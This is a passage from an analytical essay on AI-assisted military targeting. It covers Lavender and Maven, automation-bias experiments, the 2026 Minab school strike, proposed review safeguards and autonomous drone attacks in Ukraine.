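Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, gave the figures for the Gospel's output in a 2023 interview about an earlier round of fighting.

The Israeli military disputed the account of Lavender in a reply summarised by The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. The military acknowledged that Lavender existed but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems help analysts and do not replace them, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It called the published figures "baseless in fact".

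The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references sources can also produce scores, and officers can spend 20 seconds on a check that was meant to be thorough under the directives. Logs of how long each review took and how often the reviewer rejected a target would do much to resolve the disagreement, but Israel has not published any.

The main lesson, according to The Cove, is that an army using such software needs a written procedure for the person who approves the strikes, whether officers took 20 seconds or 200 and whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700. This is right about the procedure, but the figures matter a great deal for the people on the list. An error rate of 10 per cent on 37,000 names means 3,700 people are wrongly listed, compared with 37 people at a rate of 1 per cent on 3,700 names.

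If the reported figures are right, the short reviews were largely a choice. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 26 officers could cover in a month of eight-hour shifts. Unless the target is about to move, a targeting headquarters can make time for longer reviews by adding people, which a Phalanx crew cannot do.

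The machine's answer would still influence additional reviewers. The Cove cites Peter Layton, who wrote for the British institute RUSI in January 2025 that such software favours what it can count and targets that are easier to find. In his view, it encourages automation bias in its users and "action bias", a preference for acting over waiting.

### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Researchers were studying this problem in missile planning long before Maven. *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), by Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, describes a simulation in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and had to redirect them to new targets. Their decisions were significantly less accurate when the computer recommended the wrong choice. Cummings explained that people who receive a computer's solution tend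 not to look for information that contradicts it, and that time pressure makes this worse.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested decisions to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw images briefly, decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants still reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, and did much worse as a result. The participants were students and members of the public, and no real person was at risk.

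The largest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz, who had run the Pentagon's 2023 update of its autonomy policy, and Lauren Kahn. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person tried to identify aircraft, received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and this affected how readily people followed the advice.

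People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If this applies to soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking targets. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways too.

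Members of the public are imperfect stand-ins for targeting officers. Officers know the equipment, have a legal duty to verify targets and may face an inquiry if they get one wrong, which should make them more careful. But they also work long shifts, see far more proposals and have superiors who want targets. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. Studies of the public are therefore reasonable evidence that the bias exists, but poor evidence of how often a trained officer approves a bad target.

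No published experiment appears to have measured how often serving officers using a system like Maven approve false targets. The earlier studies of Patriot soldiers and Navy officers did not measure this either. The Pentagon could measure it at little cost by inserting known false targets into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers approve.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor later reported 156.

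The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had once been part of the base but was fenced off and converted into a school more than ten years earlier, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Teachers had begun calling parents to collect the children when the missiles struck.

US officials have confirmed very little. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a preliminary military finding that a US "targeting error" had led to the deaths. On 14 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, told the Senate that a US bomb may have destroyed the school (Miami Herald, 2026). Days later he told a House committee that the incident "correlated" with a US strike and called the site "an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guards] base" (Washington Examiner, *Iran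 school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*). In late June President Trump was still saying, "I don't think it was us."

Investigators reportedly submitted their full report in April. Twenty-five senators asked for it in a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), and gave the Pentagon a week to comply. The Pentagon had not released it by mid-September, and no public version seems to have appeared since.

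| Claim | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A US strike hit the site | Cooper's testimony | Official, but cautiously worded |
| An analyst identified the school years ago, and the people who developed targets did not know | An unnamed US official, speaking to the Associated Press | Reported |
| The analyst's note, from 2019, was in a tool with no connection to the main targeting database | Press reports cited by the senators | Reported; the senators add "if accurate" |
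| Later reviews of the site did not correct the database | The same reports | Reported; the same caution |
| Planners ignored warnings that the intelligence was old, for "expediency" | Further press reports cited by the senators | Alleged |
| Whoever planned the strike aimed at the school building | A UN fact-finding mission | Published finding, which the US rejects |
| Maven or another AI system proposed the school | Nobody has published evidence of this | Unknown |

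The UN mission ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That fits the reports about the database, because if planners believed that the building was still a naval facility, they would have aimed at it deliberately. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report, the State Department because it considers the UN council biased.

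#### Was it an AI error?

Within two weeks, lawmakers wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth asking whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and, if so, whether a person had verified the target, according to a letter quoted by Common Dreams. Public accounts still contain no answer. The senators' letter and the Associated Press reconstruction attribute the failure to records and reviews, and neither mentions AI.

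Stanley's figures do not show that Maven selected the school. His 13,000 targets presumably include the one in Minab, but a target can pass through Maven because an analyst took it from an old list. Still, the software cannot be cleared completely. Stanley told Congress that Maven's great advantage was replacing fragmented systems with a single shared view, but if the reports are accurate, a correct note about the school remained for seven years in a tool that the targeting database could not read.

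The human review, whatever form it took, did not stop the strike. The senators noted in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so reviewers of a fixed building on the first day should not have faced a 45-second deadline. A reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated database would have found no discrepancy, much as the two Patriot batteries' reports agreed in 2003. A recent satellite picture or a public map would have been a more independent check.

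More automation might have helped here. A program could compare every proposed target with maps of schools and hospitals, and hold back any match until somebody had explained it. It could also block any target that no analyst had reviewed within a set period. If the planners did ignore warnings about old intelligence, a warning they could dismiss was not enough to stop them from using it.

#### One mistake in 13,600?

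Cooper told the Senate that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. That count depends on how hard the military looked for mistakes, so it can't be read as an error rate of less than one in 10,000.

Senator Mark Kelly said that Cooper's command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one (Office of Senator Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). After the New York Times reported damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities, Cooper and his staff reviewed all 39 cases in a weekend and concluded that 38 did not involve US weapons. The UN mission attributed another strike, on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, to the United States and said it had killed 22 civilians. US Central Command denied responsibility. The US did not have a reliable count of wrong targets, which an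 organisation needs to work out how often its targeting software or its reviewers are wrong.

### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing was apparently the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Hawley, who had better access to the evidence, had already reached much the same view about Patriot crews. It is more useful to ask what should be added to human approval than whether approval is enough.

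NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the leaders of the House's defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. Rob Wittman, a member of the Armed Services Committee, was confident that there was a human in the loop. He may well be right, but there was probably a human in the loop at Minab too. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI for targeting and its protections for civilians.

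#### Protecting the lists

The oldest safeguard is the no-strike list, a register of schools, hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites. In 2022 Congress told the Pentagon to create a center for civilian protection, whose staff worked on updating these lists. Hegseth cut the center sharply when he took charge of the Pentagon, and the updating stopped, according to Wes Bryant, who had worked at the center. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of such cuts.

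That is only partly convincing. The analyst's note and the failure to pass it on date from about 2019, before the center existed, and Bryant says people at the Pentagon knew while he worked there that the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts did not create the error in the database, but they removed some of the people who might have found it.

#### Operator courses

Stanley says that more than 30,000 people have had training on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose AI models. That is about one in 40 of its 1.2 million users. He gives no training figure for Maven, although its users make decisions with far graver consequences.

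Training should cover more than how to use the screens. In experiments, people used an identification aid more sensibly when they were told how reliable it was, but nobody can honestly tell Maven's users how reliable it is without knowing its error rate for each kind of target and each source of data. The US has not published an evaluation of whether any course makes Maven's users better at rejecting bad targets.

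#### Second sources and second reviewers

The Cove describes an imaginary Australian commander who receives a strike proposal from an ally's software at 02:47. The software gives the proposal a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide. No published Australian doctrine explains what to check, so the commander improvises a procedure and happens to get it right.

Even if scores of 0.94 were accurate, 6 per cent of the targets that received one would be wrong, or 780 out of 13,000. The score also reflects only the data the model used. A model can assign a high probability that a picture shows a two-storey building with a wall around it without having any data on who uses the building.

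The article proposes five procedures that units could try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander repeats each one before approving.
- Somebody flags any proposal based on doubtful data, such as data from an ally or from a recently updated model.
- A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
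- The legal officer asks five fixed questions, including whether the evidence would identify a lawful target without the AI.
- After each strike, the unit records the model, its confidence and the evidence used to verify the target.

No one has tested these suggestions. The legal officer's question looks the most useful, because answering it requires evidence that does not depend on the machine. Reading a score aloud would add little if nobody knows what the score means. A second officer helps only if he looks at different evidence, as the first section's example of two checks showed. In Minab, a flag showing the date of the last review might have helped more than another signature.

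Each addition takes time, which matters for some targets. A mobile missile launcher may fire and move within minutes, and the people it is aimed at can die during the delay. This is a good reason to have separate procedures for moving and fixed targets. The Cove suggests a published grid that would set a standard for each combination of targeting phase, urgency and role for the AI. Its categories give 45 combinations, which is probably too many for a commander to remember but not too many for a program to apply.

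#### Limits on approvals

Limiting how many targets one person may approve in an hour would directly address rushed reviews, but no armed force appears to have announced such a limit. Commanders would object that an enemy could exploit it, and a fixed number would not suit every target. A minimum time for each review would not guarantee careful checking either, because an officer can wait out the time without reading anything. The rate at which officers refuse proposals would be a better warning sign. If an officer approves 500 proposals in a row, either the software is extraordinarily good or the officer has stopped checking. Planting a few errors among the proposals would show which explanation is correct.

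#### Records and outside tests

Records of why the software proposed a target would let investigators tell whether an error came from a bad model, a bad database or a careless reviewer. The Minab case shows why they are needed, because outsiders still cannot tell whether AI was involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change".

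Someone who does not depend on the software's success also has to test it. For US weapons, this is the job of the Pentagon's operational testing office. Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size, in May 2025, before the administration proposed cutting its funds. He argued that it duplicated the services' own work. But the services also buy the equipment, so they have a reason to want it to pass.

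Targeting software needs more frequent tests than a missile does because its suppliers keep changing it. A new version of a model may recognise schools less reliably than the previous one did. According to The Cove, legal scholars disagree about whether an updated or replaced model needs a new legal review. The Cove cites the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 as an example of a change of supplier while armed forces were still writing their doctrine.

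### Drones without an approving operator

Maven and the Israeli systems leave the decision to attack with a person. In Ukraine, some drones have reportedly attacked without a person making the final decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases.

In 2024 ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, apparently in a one-time test. A person had chosen the area, and the drones' software identified the people in it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." This was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people, but the account rests heavily on a manufacturer, who has a reason to make the drones sound effective. His description also suggests that the drones could not spare a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender.

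In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. The case shows what can happen when nobody can watch an attack or call it off. It is not clear evidence of a machine selecting people as targets, because the intended targets were the propane tanks.

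Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law cannot deal with such deaths, because it depends on finding a person who intended a particular attack, and these operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Others hold that whoever launches the drone remains responsible for taking precautions. The second position seems workable where the danger was foreseeable, but less so when the software does something its operators had no reason to expect. In that case, the supplier may know more about the fault than the soldier who launched the drone.

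In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience for keeping a person in the decision. He commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks that software that flags contradictions might have helped him, but that a machine cannot judge intent in a street full of civilians and rubble.

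In his own example a human makes the mistake, so it supports the software more than the human judgment he wants to protect. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, including the open ocean and structured airspace. Yet the crews of the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries all misidentified aircraft, and a machine with the same faulty IFF data would have had no better basis for deciding.

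Once a drone has lost its link, the only human decisions guiding it are those its operators made before launch. They can set the area, the hours, the type of target and how long the drone may search. They can also program it to abandon the attack if it cannot find the target they described, and check recent images for other people in the area. These precautions work reasonably well for a warship at sea or a trench that soldiers have watched all day. But the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a petrol station, where anyone could have expected civilians.
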